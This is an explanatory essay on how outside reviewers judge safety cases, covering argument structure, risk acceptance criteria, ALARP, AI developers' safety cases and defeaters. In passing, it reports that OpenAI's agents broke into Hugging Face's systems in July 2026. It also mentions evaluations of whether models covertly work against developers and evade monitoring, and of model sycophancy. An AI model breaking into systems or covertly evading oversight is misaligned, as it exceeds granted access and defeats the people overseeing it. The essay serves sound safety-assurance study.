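# How outside reviewers judge whether a safety case is believable

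## What a safety case is and who has to believe it

A safety case is a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a given use in a given setting. The organisation that builds or operates the system usually writes it. Someone else, such as a regulator, a customer or a board of directors, reads it before deciding whether the system may go into service. Britain introduced safety cases for nuclear power in 1965. The offshore oil industry, the armed forces and the makers of automated vehicles adopted them later, and since 2024 the companies that develop the most capable AI systems have begun to work with them. In all these fields, the people who write the safety case know the system far better than its readers, who have to decide how far to believe it.

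Organisations that work with safety cases mostly use the British defence definition or a close variant. The UK Ministry of Defence's *Safety Management Requirements for Defence Systems* (2023) requires a contractor to present a structured argument and evidence that together make a "compelling, comprehensible and valid case" that the system is safe for one stated use in one stated setting. An accountable person, not the contractor, decides whether the remaining risk is acceptable, using the safety case as support. This person may not have attended any design meetings.

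A safety case is comprehensible if an outside reviewer can follow it without filling gaps from memory. The usual obstacle is size. The full safety case for an aircraft includes every test report, validation report and design record the argument relies on, so most readers work from a safety case report, which summarizes the case and points to the rest. The *Manual of Air System Safety Cases*, guidance from the Military Aviation Authority, which regulates British military aircraft, warns that readers of a long written argument can get lost in the cross-references and forget how a passage relates to the overall claim.

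A safety case is valid if its evidence concerns this system, in this use, and gives good reason for the conclusion. Logicians set a stricter test, that the conclusion must follow from the premises, but safety arguments seldom meet it because they rest on samples and expert judgement. An engineer who ran the tests knows whether the test article matched the product, but an outsider has to find that out from the case. An outsider also has to learn the operational context from the case, meaning who will use the system, for what, with which permissions and under what supervision. This context matters because a case that is valid for a trainer aircraft in clear weather may be worthless for the same aircraft in combat.

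Whether an argument is strong enough to be "compelling" depends on where the reader starts. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (Buhl, Sett and colleagues, 2024) starts from distrust, treating the system as unsafe until someone makes a convincing argument that it is safe. Defence contractors must supply diverse evidence, so that an error in one item does not undermine the whole argument, and must use engineering methods that can find counter-evidence. A reader who did not see the work done has more reason to be persuaded by a search that could have found problems than by many favourable results.

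Buhl and colleagues describe three stages, in which the developer writes the case, a reviewer examines it, and a decision-maker acts on it. Sometimes a regulator is both reviewer and decision-maker. The operator is also a reader, perhaps the first. Lord Cullen, who led the inquiry into the Piper Alpha oil platform disaster, saw the safety case as a way for operators to demonstrate safety to themselves. An outside reviewer is a person or body that judges the case but took no part in designing the system or writing the case.

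### Claims, arguments and evidence

In an invented example, a hospital wants to run a small driverless linen cart along a basement corridor at night, when only trained porters are around. The manufacturer's safety case has five parts.

| Box | Content |
|---|---|
| Top-level claim | The cart is acceptably safe to carry linen in the basement corridor at night, with only trained porters present. |
| Claim about hazards | The cart can seriously injure people only by running into them. |
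| Claim about braking | The cart stops before it touches anyone in its path. |
| Evidence about hazards | The record of a workshop in which engineers and porters listed every way they could think of for the cart to hurt someone. |
| Evidence about braking | The results of 300 runs towards a dummy. The cart stopped short every time. |

A claim is a statement that is either true or false, and the top-level claim is the statement about safety that the case has to establish. Evidence is the test results, analyses, records and expert judgements on which the claims rest. The table has no row for the argument, which is the reasoning that connects the claims and evidence. Part of the argument is easy to supply. If collision is the only serious danger and the cart never collides with anyone, no serious danger remains. The step from the 300 runs to the claim about braking is harder, because the runs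 used a dummy standing upright on a dry floor, and a real porter might be kneeling to pick up a dropped sheet. The manufacturer may have a good answer (perhaps the sensor scans at ankle height), but if the case omits it, the reader has to invent it.

People who write safety cases often concentrate on the evidence and don't explain how it connects to the safety requirements. The Military Aviation Authority's manual takes this point from Tim Kelly, an academic at York who wrote on safety arguments. In Kelly's account, an argument is unfounded without evidence, but even a large amount of evidence needs an argument to explain it.

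Two notations show the argument in a diagram. Goal Structuring Notation draws claims as "goals", lines of reasoning as "strategies" and items of evidence as "solutions", running down from the top-level claim. Claims-Argument-Evidence uses a different kind of box for claims, arguments and evidence. A diagram does not guarantee that anyone has done the reasoning. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026), a critique of AI safety cases by specialists in safety assurance and law, describes a published AI example in which the claim that a system poses no risk of novel cyberattack is linked directly to evidence, with no argument between them.

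### Checking rules and judging arguments

Under older safety law, reviewers only had to check whether specific rules had been followed. Until 1974, British workplaces followed separate regulations for each industry, which officials wrote after accidents and which prescribed specific solutions. Such a rule for the hospital cart might cap its speed at four kilometres an hour and require a padded bumper. An inspector would measure the speed and look at the bumper. Two competent inspectors would nearly always agree, and neither would have to judge whether a slow, padded cart is safe, because whoever wrote the rule had already decided that for the carts in use at the time.

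Regulators could not keep such rules up to date with new technology. After a series of accidents between the 1960s and the 1980s, critics also objected that the rules gave developers little reason to examine the safety of their systems as a whole. The Health and Safety at Work Act of 1974 set goals and let those responsible for the risks decide how to meet them. The Act did not require safety cases, but their use spread as a way for operators to show that they had met the goals. Defence procurement made a similar change in 2005. According to Hamilton's *A New Concept in Defence Safety Standards*, the defence ministry stopped mandating particular processes and told suppliers to justify their systems with explicit arguments.

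This gave suppliers more freedom, and it meant that reviewers could no longer rely on a checklist. A defence contractor still has to include evidence that the system meets the relevant laws and codes, but that is now only one part of the case. The reviewer has to judge whether an argument the supplier designed, using evidence the supplier chose, establishes the top-level claim, and two competent reviewers may well disagree.

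Buhl and colleagues found little empirical evidence that safety cases work, though practitioners mostly consider them effective. Buhl and colleagues also report the persistent criticism that safety cases create false assurance because an adequate one is very difficult to write and very difficult to review, which is the outsider's job.

### A true conclusion, a supporting case and a persuaded reader

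Whether the cart is safe, whether the safety case supports the claim that it is safe, and whether the hospital's manager believes that claim are separate questions, and the answers can easily differ. The cart may be safe even though the manufacturer ran all 300 tests on last year's model, in which case the safety case doesn't support its true conclusion. A careful case may support a conclusion that turns out to be false because of a rare sensor fault that no reasonable test programme would have caught. And the manager may believe the manufacturer because the document is long and the diagrams are attractive.

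The safety case for Britain's Nimrod aircraft shows how little length adds to a safety case's value. In 2006 the Royal Air Force lost Nimrod XV230 in Afghanistan. Haddon-Cave (2017), the judge who had led the review of the loss, recalled in a speech that the ministry had outsourced the Nimrod safety case in 2004–5 and that this "produced a large amount of paper". Safety engineers call this kind of failing "paper safety": an organisation's staff assemble a document to confirm what it already believes, and reviewers approve it without real scrutiny. Feakins and colleagues see a related worry in the AI debate. The alignment researcher Greenblatt has argued that safety cases have bad effects on how developers think and that developers would do better to concentrate on collecting evidence. Feakins and colleagues reply that a properly made safety case gathers evidence about risk throughout development.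 That answers the objection for properly made cases, but a reader still has to judge whether a particular case is one of them.

The Military Aviation Authority's manual compares someone writing a safety case to a defence lawyer, who has to explain to a jury why the evidence supports the claim. Unlike a defendant's innocence, though, a system's safety is not presumed. The comparison is apt in a way that should make readers wary, because a defence lawyer's job is to persuade the jury whether or not the client did it, and the jury depends on cross-examination for protection.

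For an outside reviewer, credibility can usefully be defined as warranted belief. A safety case is credible to readers who believe its conclusion because the case supports it, and who have been able to check that it does. Reviewers can inspect this support, but they cannot know on the day of the decision whether the conclusion is true. A year without accidents therefore does not vindicate a poor case. An accident is a strong reason to look again at a good case, but it does not by itself prove that the reviewers were wrong to accept it.

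### Other checks that outsiders make

In AI, people use "third-party assessment" for several activities that answer different questions. The term covers review by any outside body that has no legal power over the developer. Frontier Model Forum's *Third-Party Assessments* (2025), a technical report from an association of AI developers, sorts the field by purpose:

- Confirmation examines the developer's own work. Assessors may re-run the developer's tests, review whether the test designs measure what they claim to measure, or carry out a "holistic review" of the reasoning from results to safety conclusions.
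- Robustness work applies methods of the assessor's choosing, including deliberate attacks on the safeguards.
- Supplementation lends the developer expertise or staff that it lacks, for instance biosecurity specialists who help to design a test.

The Forum's typology classifies the review of a safety case as holistic review. The reviewer traces the chain from evidence to conclusion and looks for weak inferences and unstated assumptions, such as treating a failure to find a danger as proof that there is none. The Forum acknowledges several limits. Documents describe the intended design, which may differ from the system in operation. The review captures one moment, and its quality varies with the reviewer. Without hands-on testing, reviewers are also poorly placed to discover new ways around a safeguard. The Forum's members are the companies under assessment, so the typology is best read as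 a description of current practice, not a standard for it.

Testing a model produces evidence for a safety case. If a tester finds that a model fails to complete a set of hacking exercises, somebody still has to argue in the safety case that this failure means the model is safe in use. Alex Mallen of Redwood Research, a nonprofit that studies loss of control over AI, told NPR in *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026) that it is very difficult to ensure such results mean much outside the test settings.

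A compliance review starts from a company's safety framework, its published plan for assessing and reducing the risks of all its most capable models. Homewood, Williams and colleagues (2025), in *Third-party compliance reviews for frontier AI safety frameworks*, propose that an outside firm check whether the company does what its framework promises. The reviewers might read organisation charts and internal reports, interview staff and inspect monitoring systems. In the more thorough versions, they would first turn the framework into a list of controls and then check each one. Homewood and colleagues distinguish this from an adequacy review, which examines whether the framework and the company's use of it are good enough to contain the risk. A company could follow its framework fully and still fail an adequacy review. A safety case may rely on a framework, but according to Buhl and colleagues,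 whoever writes it must then justify the framework too, for example by explaining why a model that falls below a given capability threshold is safe to release.

An assessor can also set the developer's argument aside and assess the risk independently. This may uncover hazards that the developer never listed, which a reviewer working through the developer's argument can easily miss. It is less useful for finding faults in the argument itself, because if the assessor and the developer reach different conclusions, nobody yet knows which step of the developer's reasoning failed.

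OpenAI's agreements with four outside organisations in late 2026 cover different kinds of work, but none of the assignments described in ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* is to judge a written safety case. Apollo Research will assess whether models could covertly work against their developers' intentions and whether existing safeguards would detect this. Transluce will look for gaps in OpenAI's own alignment tests. METR will assess alignment and monitoring in the company's largest reinforcement learning run, and Goodfire will analyse models during training, mainly to help OpenAI's researchers. Apollo's task comes close to an independent account of one risk, Transluce's is a review of test methods, and Goodfire's mostly supplements OpenAI's own work.

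### How AI developers came to the method

Two groups of researchers brought the method to AI in 2024. Clymer and colleagues proposed a framework for arguing that an AI system is unlikely to cause catastrophic harm, and Buhl and colleagues set out how companies and governments could use such arguments. In the simplest type, the "inability argument", a developer uses tests to show that a model lacks the capabilities to cause a catastrophe even if it tried. Buhl and colleagues expected this to be enough for the systems of that time. For more dangerous models, developers would have to argue that their safeguards work or that the model will not use its capabilities to do harm, and Buhl and colleagues noted that nobody yet knew how to do this reliably. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body, made safety cases a research topic that year and published worked sketches. Anthropic and Google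 DeepMind included safety cases in their safety frameworks.

Safety cases went by different names from the start. Anthropic's 2025 policy, which *All the lab's AI safety plans* (2025) quotes, commits the company to an "affirmative case" that identifies the most pressing risks from models with misaligned goals and explains how the company has reduced them to acceptable levels. The risk reports of 2025 and 2026, some of which METR has reviewed externally, also function as safety cases, because in them a developer argues that the risk from its models is at a stated level.

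Feakins and colleagues think that most of the AI literature has adopted the term "safety case" without much of the practice behind it. In their reading, AI researchers argue that a finished model is safe to release because testing found nothing wrong with it. Aircraft engineers also test their engines, but they base the claim of safety on decisions made throughout design and manufacture, and they keep the case up to date until the aircraft is retired. The difference matters to reviewers because a case that begins at release gives them no record of the decisions that shaped the system.

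OpenAI has since moved the safety argument to an earlier stage of a model's development. In July 2026 its agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models, and in September it published proposals on how to make a safety case for training a new model. The blogger TheZvi, in *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*, doubted that the proposals would be enough but thought that full adoption would put the field far ahead of current practice. By November, OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) reported that the company had introduced safety cases and that a model must pass a safety review before it moves from research to internal use, and again before release. OpenAI names its own Safety Advisory Group and a committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board as the readers for these decisions.

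## Stating what counts as safe enough

A safety case needs an acceptance criterion, which is the stated level of risk, or other test, that a system must meet to count as safe enough. Suppose the manufacturer of the hospital's linen cart shows beyond dispute that the cart will injure one porter every twenty years. One reviewer compares this with the back injuries of porters who push carts by hand, and passes the case. Another thinks no machine should injure hospital staff, and rejects it. More testing would not settle the disagreement, because the reviewers agree on the facts but not on how much harm is acceptable, and the manufacturer never stated a criterion.

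Kelly (2003), in *A Systematic Approach to Safety Case Management*, notes that nobody can achieve absolute safety, so "acceptably" safe means safe enough by some definition of tolerable risk. If the developer doesn't define tolerable risk, reviewers fall back on their own standards, and the developer can still choose a standard after seeing the test results.

### The parts of a complete top-level claim

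A level of risk means little until the developer specifies which system and use it applies to. Kelly expects the writer to state the version of the system, its boundaries with neighbouring systems, its expected lifetime and any exclusions. Buhl and colleagues also want to know which later changes would require a new case. A complete top-level claim has seven parts once the harm and the decision are added. In the table below, the cart entries are invented, and the AI model entries follow a sketch by Buhl and colleagues.

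| Part | Linen cart | AI model |
|---|---|---|
| Harm | Injury to a porter whom the cart hits | Deaths in an event that the model causes |
| Severity | Any injury that needs hospital treatment | 1,000 or more deaths |
| Likelihood | Less than 1 in 10,000 a year for each porter | Less than 1 in 10 million a year |
| System and version | This year's cart with its current software, excluding the lifts | A named model, plus an AI monitor that flags suspected misuse to staff |
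| Operational context | Basement corridor at night, trained porters only | Online access for anyone with a free account |
| Period of validity | Two years, or until the next software update | Until better prompting and add-on software have brought more than a year's expected progress |
| Decision | Whether the hospital may start the night service | Whether the developer may release the model |

A gap in any row gives the developer leeway. If the claim omits the version, tests on last year's cart seem to count. If it omits the decision, the developer can reuse a case written for internal use to support public release. Undefined terms create similar leeway. Google DeepMind, for example, left "severe harm" undefined in a published case.

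Reviewers should be suspicious of what a safety case excludes. Kelly gives sabotage as an example of something a safety case may leave out, which is reasonable for many machines. But an AI developer who excluded deliberate misuse would leave out much of the danger that worries people. A claim that a system is safe for every use, however, is very hard to support. Buhl and colleagues point out that nobody can examine all the situations in which a general-purpose model might cause harm, and suggest that developers of more capable models may have to write safety cases for specific applications instead.

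### Limits on the yearly risk

The simplest kind of criterion is a numerical limit on risk. The best-known British limits come from the Health and Safety Executive (HSE), the national regulator of workplace safety. HSE's *Reducing Risks, Protecting People* (2001) divides risks into three regions. Risks in the top region are unacceptable except in unusual circumstances, those in the middle are tolerable, and those in the bottom are "broadly acceptable". The Office for Nuclear Regulation (ONR) explains how it applies this scheme to reactors in *Risk-informed regulatory decision-making* (2024). According to that document, tolerable does not mean acceptable. People tolerate a risk in return for some benefit, trusting that someone keeps it under control and will reduce it further when possible.

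| Risk | Unacceptable above | Broadly acceptable below |
|---|---|---|
| Death of a worker, any industry (HSE) | 1 in 1,000 a year | 1 in a million a year |
| Death of a member of the public, any industry (HSE) | 1 in 10,000 a year | 1 in a million a year |
| Accident at a major industrial site that kills 50 or more (HSE) | 1 in 5,000 a year | – |
| Death of a person off site from a nuclear accident (ONR) | 1 in 10,000 a year | 1 in a million a year |
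| Nuclear accidents that kill 100 or more (ONR) | 1 in 100,000 a year | 1 in 10 million a year |

The limits for individuals and the limits for large accidents measure different things, and a system can meet the first while failing the second. Imagine an AI system with a 1 in 100 chance each year of killing 1,000 people at random in a country of 60 million. The yearly risk to each resident is

1/100 × 1,000/60,000,000 = 1 in 6 million,

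which is well inside the broadly acceptable region. Yet the chance of the disaster itself is fifty times HSE's limit for accidents with 50 or more deaths. For AI systems that could harm many people at once, a criterion stated only as risk per person would be close to useless.

A reviewer can check whether the developer's estimate falls below the limit and whether it covers the person most exposed. The limit itself is a value judgement. HSE derived the figure of 1 in 5,000 from the industrial plants at Canvey Island on the Thames. Parliament discussed the risk to people living nearby, and ministers decided that it was just tolerable after improvements. HSE warns that the figure may not be valid for very different risks, such as a burst dam or a crush in a sports stadium, so anyone applying it to AI needs to justify doing so.

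Meeting an upper limit is also a modest achievement, because HSE set its limits on individual risk with the hardest activities to control in mind. Most industries do far better. In 1999–2000 the death rate for British construction workers was about 1 in 21,000, so a workplace that only just met the limit of 1 in 1,000 would be about twenty times as deadly as a building site. Even a very low risk can still call for action. Gas killed about 1 in 1.5 million people a year in the late 1990s, which is below the broadly acceptable level, but HSE still took firm action because some of the deaths involved landlords who had endangered their tenants by skipping cheap safety checks.

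### As low as reasonably practicable

British law requires those responsible for a risk to reduce it "so far as is reasonably practicable", even if it is already under a limit. Specialists call a risk reduced this far ALARP, for "as low as reasonably practicable". The duty applies at every level of risk, including the broadly acceptable region.

The test comes from *Edwards v. National Coal Board* (1949), where the Court of Appeal considered whether it was reasonably practicable to secure the roof and sides of a road in a mine. The court weighed the risk against the money, time and trouble needed to remove it. An owner may refuse a safety measure only if there is a "gross disproportion" between the two. The court also held, in a passage that HSE quotes in its guidance, that cost should count for less as the risk grows.

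In money terms, let *B* be the value of the harm that a measure would prevent, *C* its cost, and *d* the factor at which disproportion becomes gross. The measure is then required whenever

*C* ≤ *d* × *B*.

There is no official formula for *d*. HSE judges each case on its circumstances but reports rules of thumb from nuclear regulation: up to 3 for risks to workers, 2 for low risks to the public and 10 for high ones. If a new barrier would prevent harm worth £200,000, an operator might have to spend up to £600,000 on it to protect workers, or up to £2 million to protect the public from a high risk.

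A reviewer can start from "relevant good practice", the standards of control that the regulator already recognises as satisfying the law. If the developer has departed from them, the case should explain why. The reviewer can then check which further measures the developer considered, how it costed them, and whether its conclusion holds when the uncertain inputs change. HSE does not accept a cost-benefit calculation as the only argument or as a reason to fall below good practice, and ONR does not accept an operator's inability to afford a measure as a reason for omitting it. The price put on a life and the size of *d* remain value judgements.

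ALARP is harder to apply to advanced AI. Feakins and colleagues observe that developers in other industries can derive specific safety requirements from regulations and standards, while frontier AI developers have no such body of standards. So ALARP lacks much of its usual starting point. They also raise the problem that if there is even a negligible chance that a model will end humanity, the harm and the risk both seem infinite. They think ALARP eases this problem, because whoever is responsible for the risk may go ahead once further reductions would be grossly disproportionate to the gain. Under the inequality, it seems not to, because if *B* is infinite, no finite cost is disproportionate and the developer could never stop adding safeguards. To get an answer, somebody has to give the catastrophe a finite value or set a limit on its probability. British regulators already combine ALARP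 with limits, partly because some risks are too high even after every reasonable measure has been taken.

### No worse than what exists, and "unreasonable" risk

A developer can also argue by comparison. Buhl and colleagues report that makers of automated vehicles commonly commit to showing that the car is at least as safe as a human driver. ONR similarly requires new reactor designs to be no less safe than a comparable plant operating or under construction anywhere in the world.

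This criterion is attractive because reviewers can take the number from the existing system's record. For an automated car, they can check whether the human figures come from similar roads and weather and cover the same kinds of crash. Someone still has to choose which human drivers to compare the car with. The average includes drunk and exhausted drivers, so a car that only equals it may be worse than a sober, attentive person. A car could also match the total number of deaths while killing more pedestrians and fewer passengers, and a reviewer cannot determine from accident statistics whether that is acceptable.

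In AI the choice of comparison matters even more, because new models appear so often. If each model only has to be no worse than those already on sale, the least careful company sets the standard for all. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, the company's account of how it meets AI rules in California and the European Union, partly addresses this problem. For chemical and biological weapons, it compares how much a model helps novices with how much the tools available in 2021 would help them. Fixing the year keeps the baseline from shifting with each release, but a reviewer still needs to know how much extra help is too much.

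Car engineers use a criterion with no number in it. ISO 26262, the international standard for the functional safety of road vehicles, defines safety as the absence of unreasonable risk, and treats a risk as unreasonable if society's moral standards make it unacceptable in the given context. Nobody can measure that directly, so in practice reviewers rely on the standard's "integrity levels". As Feakins and colleagues describe such levels, a developer assesses the risk to determine the level that the safety measures must reach, then shows how the design achieves it. A reviewer can check each step, but to conclude that a car that passes them all is free of unreasonable risk, the reviewer must trust that the people who wrote the standard judged society's values correctly.

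### Harm thresholds for AI

California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act (SB 53) and the European Union's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice both call on developers to explain how they handle the most serious risks. OpenAI wrote its governance framework to satisfy both. The framework covers severe harms, including foreseeable and material risks that a model will materially contribute to more than 50 deaths, or to $1 billion of property damage or losses, in a single incident.

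OpenAI's definition resembles HSE's criterion for industrial sites, which also starts at 50 deaths, but HSE also specifies a frequency. OpenAI's definition sets the severity but describes the likelihood only as "foreseeable and material". It determines which risks the company must examine, but not the level at which they become too high. A developer could list every risk that meets the definition, and a reviewer would still not know whether the model was safe enough.

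OpenAI's procedure for accepting risk starts by sorting models into tiers by capability. A model in the top tier for cyberattacks, for instance, can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-defended critical systems without human help. The company uses all the evidence to make a "holistic judgment" about whether a model has reached a new threshold. It then considers the safeguards, adds a safety margin and decides whether the remaining risk is within "acceptable levels". If it isn't, OpenAI will not deploy the model without further safeguards. The company also promises to record why it finds the risk acceptable and what might overturn that conclusion. It says that it estimates the probability of harm for most of the risks, but it doesn't say what probability would be acceptable.

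Buhl and colleagues call such tests proxy criteria, because the developer measures something related to risk, such as capability, instead of the risk itself. Proxy criteria are practical because a reviewer can repeat a capability test and compare the score with the threshold, but the developer still has to justify the threshold. Buhl and colleagues expect early safety cases to use proxies and think developers should move towards direct measures of risk as methods improve.

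Authors also use "catastrophe" for harms of different sizes. Clymer and colleagues' 2024 framework counts thousands of deaths or billions of dollars in damage as catastrophic. Buhl and colleagues give tens of thousands of deaths or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage as examples. Someone who reads that a model poses little risk of "catastrophe" may be thinking of a much smaller event than the one its developer studied.

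### What verbal levels hide

Suppose a developer's risk report concludes that the risk of catastrophe from a new model is "very low but not negligible". The UK's Health and Safety Executive (HSE) uses "very low" to mean a risk to an individual of about 1 in a million a year. The developer may mean 1 in 1,000, and may be counting per release rather than per year, but a reader couldn't tell from the wording.

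If a company makes ten releases a year, each with a 1 in 1,000 chance of causing a catastrophe, and the chances are independent, the probability of at least one catastrophe in a year is

1 − (1 − 0.001)¹⁰ = 0.00996,

or about 1%. Over ten years at this pace the probability reaches about 9.5%. If five companies did the same, it would be almost 5% in a single year. Had the developer meant 1 in a million per release, the company's yearly figure would be 1 in 100,000. The same four or five words cover both situations.

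Assuming independence is a simplification, because the ten models may share a safeguard. If that safeguard either protects them all or fails for them all, the yearly chance could stay as low as 1 in 1,000. The chance cannot exceed 1% however the releases are related, so a cautious reviewer can add up the individual risks.

A yearly limit on risk also implies a limit for each release. A company that makes ten releases a year and wants to stay below 1 in 5,000, HSE's limit for an accident with 50 deaths, has to keep each release below about 1 in 50,000. To stay below the limit of 1 in 100,000 set by ONR, Britain's nuclear regulator, it has to keep each release below about 1 in a million. Reviewers can't detect a breach of either limit from the safety case for a single model unless its author says how much of the yearly total that model may use. ONR avoids this problem by setting its target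 for the total risk from accidents at a site.

### Who should set the criterion

At present, AI developers mostly set their own acceptance criteria. The usual defence is that they understand the technology best and that somebody has to choose while the law sets no criterion. Buhl and colleagues give good reasons for leaving the choice of safety *practices* to developers, who have more information, money and expertise than regulators. Those reasons are weaker for the acceptance criterion, because knowing how a model works helps an engineer estimate the chance that it will kill a thousand people but gives the engineer no special authority on how large a chance other people should bear. The engineer's employer also profits from the release. Defenders of the present arrangement can answer that a criterion the developer publishes beforehand is better than none, because outsiders can at least criticise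 it. Buhl and colleagues therefore want reviewers to assess the criterion too whenever the developer has chosen it.

In regulated industries, the regulator typically decides what counts as safe enough. HSE's upper limit on risk is ten times stricter for the public than for workers, on the ground that the public has the risk imposed on it. A company weighing its own costs has little reason to draw that distinction. But Buhl and colleagues mention the danger that a regulator which relies on companies for information will end up doing them favours. A public authority can also leave its criterion unstated, as US officials do when they vet AI models without a published standard. Publishing the criterion partly protects against both problems, since outsiders can then compare decisions with it.

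Others would involve the people at risk. Feakins and colleagues think users, regulators, developers and others affected need to decide how much remaining risk to tolerate. HSE says its boundaries came from long deliberation and negotiation that reflected the values of those involved. But the public may never agree. HSE itself found no accepted way to weigh a child's death against an old person's, or to account for the special dread of cancer. The Canvey Island decision suggests that full agreement may be unnecessary, because ministers only had to decide whether the risk from one group of plants was tolerable. The people living near those plants, however, had a parliament that could discuss their risk, whereas an AI model released in California can harm people who have no vote there.

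### Numbers for risks without a track record

Some sceptics reject the whole exercise because they think a probability for an unprecedented disaster is invented precision. They can cite the nuclear regulator, ONR, which acknowledges that rare, severe accidents leave little experience to learn from and are very difficult to quantify. ONR judges security against deliberate attacks qualitatively, without numerical estimates, because an intelligent adversary plans and adapts. Much of the feared harm from AI involves such adversaries, whether human attackers or, in loss-of-control scenarios, the model itself. Feakins and colleagues expect many of safety engineering's quantitative methods to work poorly for AI, and find that most existing safety arguments for it are qualitative.

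Defenders of numerical targets can reply that nobody has watched a reactor for 100,000 years either, yet ONR sets its target for accidents with 100 or more deaths. For complex and hazardous plants, ONR also wants an analysis of probabilities alongside the engineering arguments. It expects operators to use this analysis to find weak points in the plant as well as to compare the total with the target. Sceptics can fairly answer that nuclear engineers build their estimates from the failure rates of pumps and valves, which have a track record, and that a neural network has no comparable parts.

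The two sides are partly arguing about different numbers. The sceptics object to estimates, such as a developer's claim that the chance of disaster *is* 1 in a million. A criterion only specifies how small the chance *must be*, and society can set one before anybody knows how to show that a system meets it. For attacks by adversaries, the criterion may have to be something other than a number, such as a list of attacks that the safeguards must withstand, and the reviewer then has to ask why that list is long enough. If the criterion is a number and the developer can't tell whether the risk is 1 in 1,000 or 1 in a million, the reviewer should conclude that the case has not met it. Buhl and colleagues start by assuming that a system is unsafe until someone shows otherwise, so the developer bears the consequences of that uncertainty.

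## Checking the argument step by step

A developer who has stated an acceptance criterion still has to show that the system meets it. An outside reviewer checks the argument one step at a time, asking whether the upper claim would have to be true if all the claims below it were true. The reviewer can leave until later whether the lower claims are in fact true. Checking the reasoning requires no test data or access to the system, so an outsider can often do it as well as the developer.

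The last step in the safety case for the hospital's linen cart has a gap that is easy to miss. The step concludes that nobody should get hurt, because the cart can seriously injure people only by running into them and it stops before it touches anyone in its path. Both claims could be true and a porter standing beside the cart, outside its path, could still break a leg, because the rear of a long cart may swing outwards as it turns a corner. The manufacturer may be able to repair the step, perhaps by adding a sensor at the side, but only after someone has noticed the gap.

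### Warrants

A warrant is the reason lower claims or evidence justify the claim above them. The philosopher Stephen Toulmin described warrants in the 1950s, and Hawkins (2025) traces all the notations for safety arguments back to his model in *Developing Compelling Safety Cases*. The model also includes "backing", the support for the warrant itself, and "rebuttals", the circumstances in which the claim would fail. In the cart's safety case, the record of 300 runs towards a dummy supports the claim about braking. The warrant is that a cart which stops for a dummy also stops for a porter. A study of how the sensor responds to dummies and to people would be backing, and a kneeling porter might be a rebuttal.

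Writers of safety cases often leave out warrants because the connection seems obvious to them. A reviewer can recover one by finishing the sentence "this is enough because ...". Many steps rely on a list. For example, a manufacturer might argue that a machine is safe because its engineers have dealt with three hazards. This is enough only if there is no fourth hazard and the three don't make one another worse. In *Assurance 2.0*, Bloomfield and Rushby (2020) call such a statement a "side claim" and expect the writer to support it with evidence, like any other claim.

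Bloomfield and Rushby want every step of a finished safety case to be deductive, meaning that the upper claim must be true if the lower claims and the side claim are. Safety arguments seldom meet this strict test, but here it applies only to the reasoning. The evidence at the bottom can be merely plausible, in which case the conclusion is too. This helps reviewers because the assumptions that connect the claims have to be stated. If tests on a dummy don't prove that the cart stops for people, the manufacturer has to write down "the sensor responds to people as it does to dummies", and the reviewer can ask for the evidence. When engineers can't yet complete a step, Bloomfield and Rushby suggest adding a side claim that amounts to "something missing here", with no evidence under it, so that the gap stays visible.

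### Defeaters and how developers answer them

A defeater is a specific doubt that would break a step of the argument if true. "The case might be wrong" doesn't count, because nobody could investigate it. *Evaluating the Effectiveness of GPT-4 Turbo in Creating Defeaters for Assurance Cases* (2024) sorts defeaters by their target. The cart examples below are invented.

| Kind of defeater | Target | Example |
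|---|---|---|
| Rebutting | A claim | A cart of the same model hit a porter at another hospital last month. |
| Undermining | A piece of evidence | The engineer who recorded the 300 runs left out those in which the sensor failed to start. |
| Undercutting | The link between the support and the claim | The dummy stood upright, but porters sometimes kneel. |

The accident at the other hospital is a rebutting defeater, because it is a reason to think that the cart is dangerous. The missing runs and the upright dummy are undercutting defeaters, which remove a reason to believe the cart is safe without showing that it is dangerous. A reviewer who reports that a safety case fails should say which kind they found, because a developer may be able to answer an undercutting defeater with one more test, while a rebutting one may require a new design.

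Hawkins describes five ways for a developer to answer a challenge and applies them to a hypothetical insulin pump. The pump's safety case covers three hazards: low blood sugar, high blood sugar, and infection.

- The developer can show that the challenge is mistaken. Someone asks whether patients might modify the pump, and the team replies that its tests show the pump to be tamper-proof.
- The developer can change the system or the argument. Earlier pumps caused allergic reactions, which the list of hazards omits, so the team adds the hazard and a new claim about it.
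- The developer can give reasons for confidence in a document or a test. If the design document may not match the pump that leaves the factory, the team describes who wrote it, who checked it and how the company controls revisions.
- Some challenges concern the way people use the system. The team can't know in advance whether users will follow the guide, so it commits to training and audits, and some of the evidence arrives only once the pump is in use.
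- For dangers that may appear later, the developer can set up monitoring, such as a way for users to report hazards that nobody foresaw.

A developer may also leave a weakness in place. If someone has assessed the risk and accepted it, the weakness becomes a residual doubt. Feakins and colleagues sketch how this could work for a language model that has learned about chemical and biological weapons. The developer can't remove all such material from the training data, so it trains the model on human feedback to refuse dangerous requests. Because this training is imperfect, the developer adds "deliberative alignment", a further safeguard meant to catch harmful requests that still succeed. Whoever is responsible for the risk must then decide whether to accept the remaining problems, including that training on human feedback can make a model more sycophantic. A reviewer can ask who made that decision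 and on what grounds. If there is no answer, the weakness is an open defeater.

Reviewers also check the defeaters (possible reasons to doubt the argument) that the developer has dismissed. *Defeater Cards* (2026) proposes a standard record for each defeater, with the reason for including or dismissing it, the assumptions behind that judgement and the possible damage to the argument. It also warns of "confidence-inflating" defeaters, which are trivial doubts that make the argument seem thoroughly tested when a developer lists and dismisses many of them.

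Some safety engineers summarise the state of an argument with a score that is easy to inflate. *How do practitioners gain confidence in assurance cases?* (2024) explains that this score, a "Baconian probability", has the form *x*|*y*, where *y* is the number of defeaters (reasons to doubt the argument) and *x* is the number that someone has resolved. An argument with five resolved defeaters and one fatal open one scores 5|6. Adding and resolving thirty trivial defeaters raises the score to 35|36 but leaves the fatal one open, so a reviewer learns more from reading the open defeater than from the score.

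### Assurance 2.0

Robin Bloomfield, a safety engineer, and John Rushby, a computer scientist, combined these checks into a method called Assurance 2.0. It applies to assurance cases, which are arguments like safety cases but may concern security or another critical property. Its aim is "indefeasible" confidence, which means that people have dealt with every doubt they know of and no credible doubt remains that could change the conclusion.

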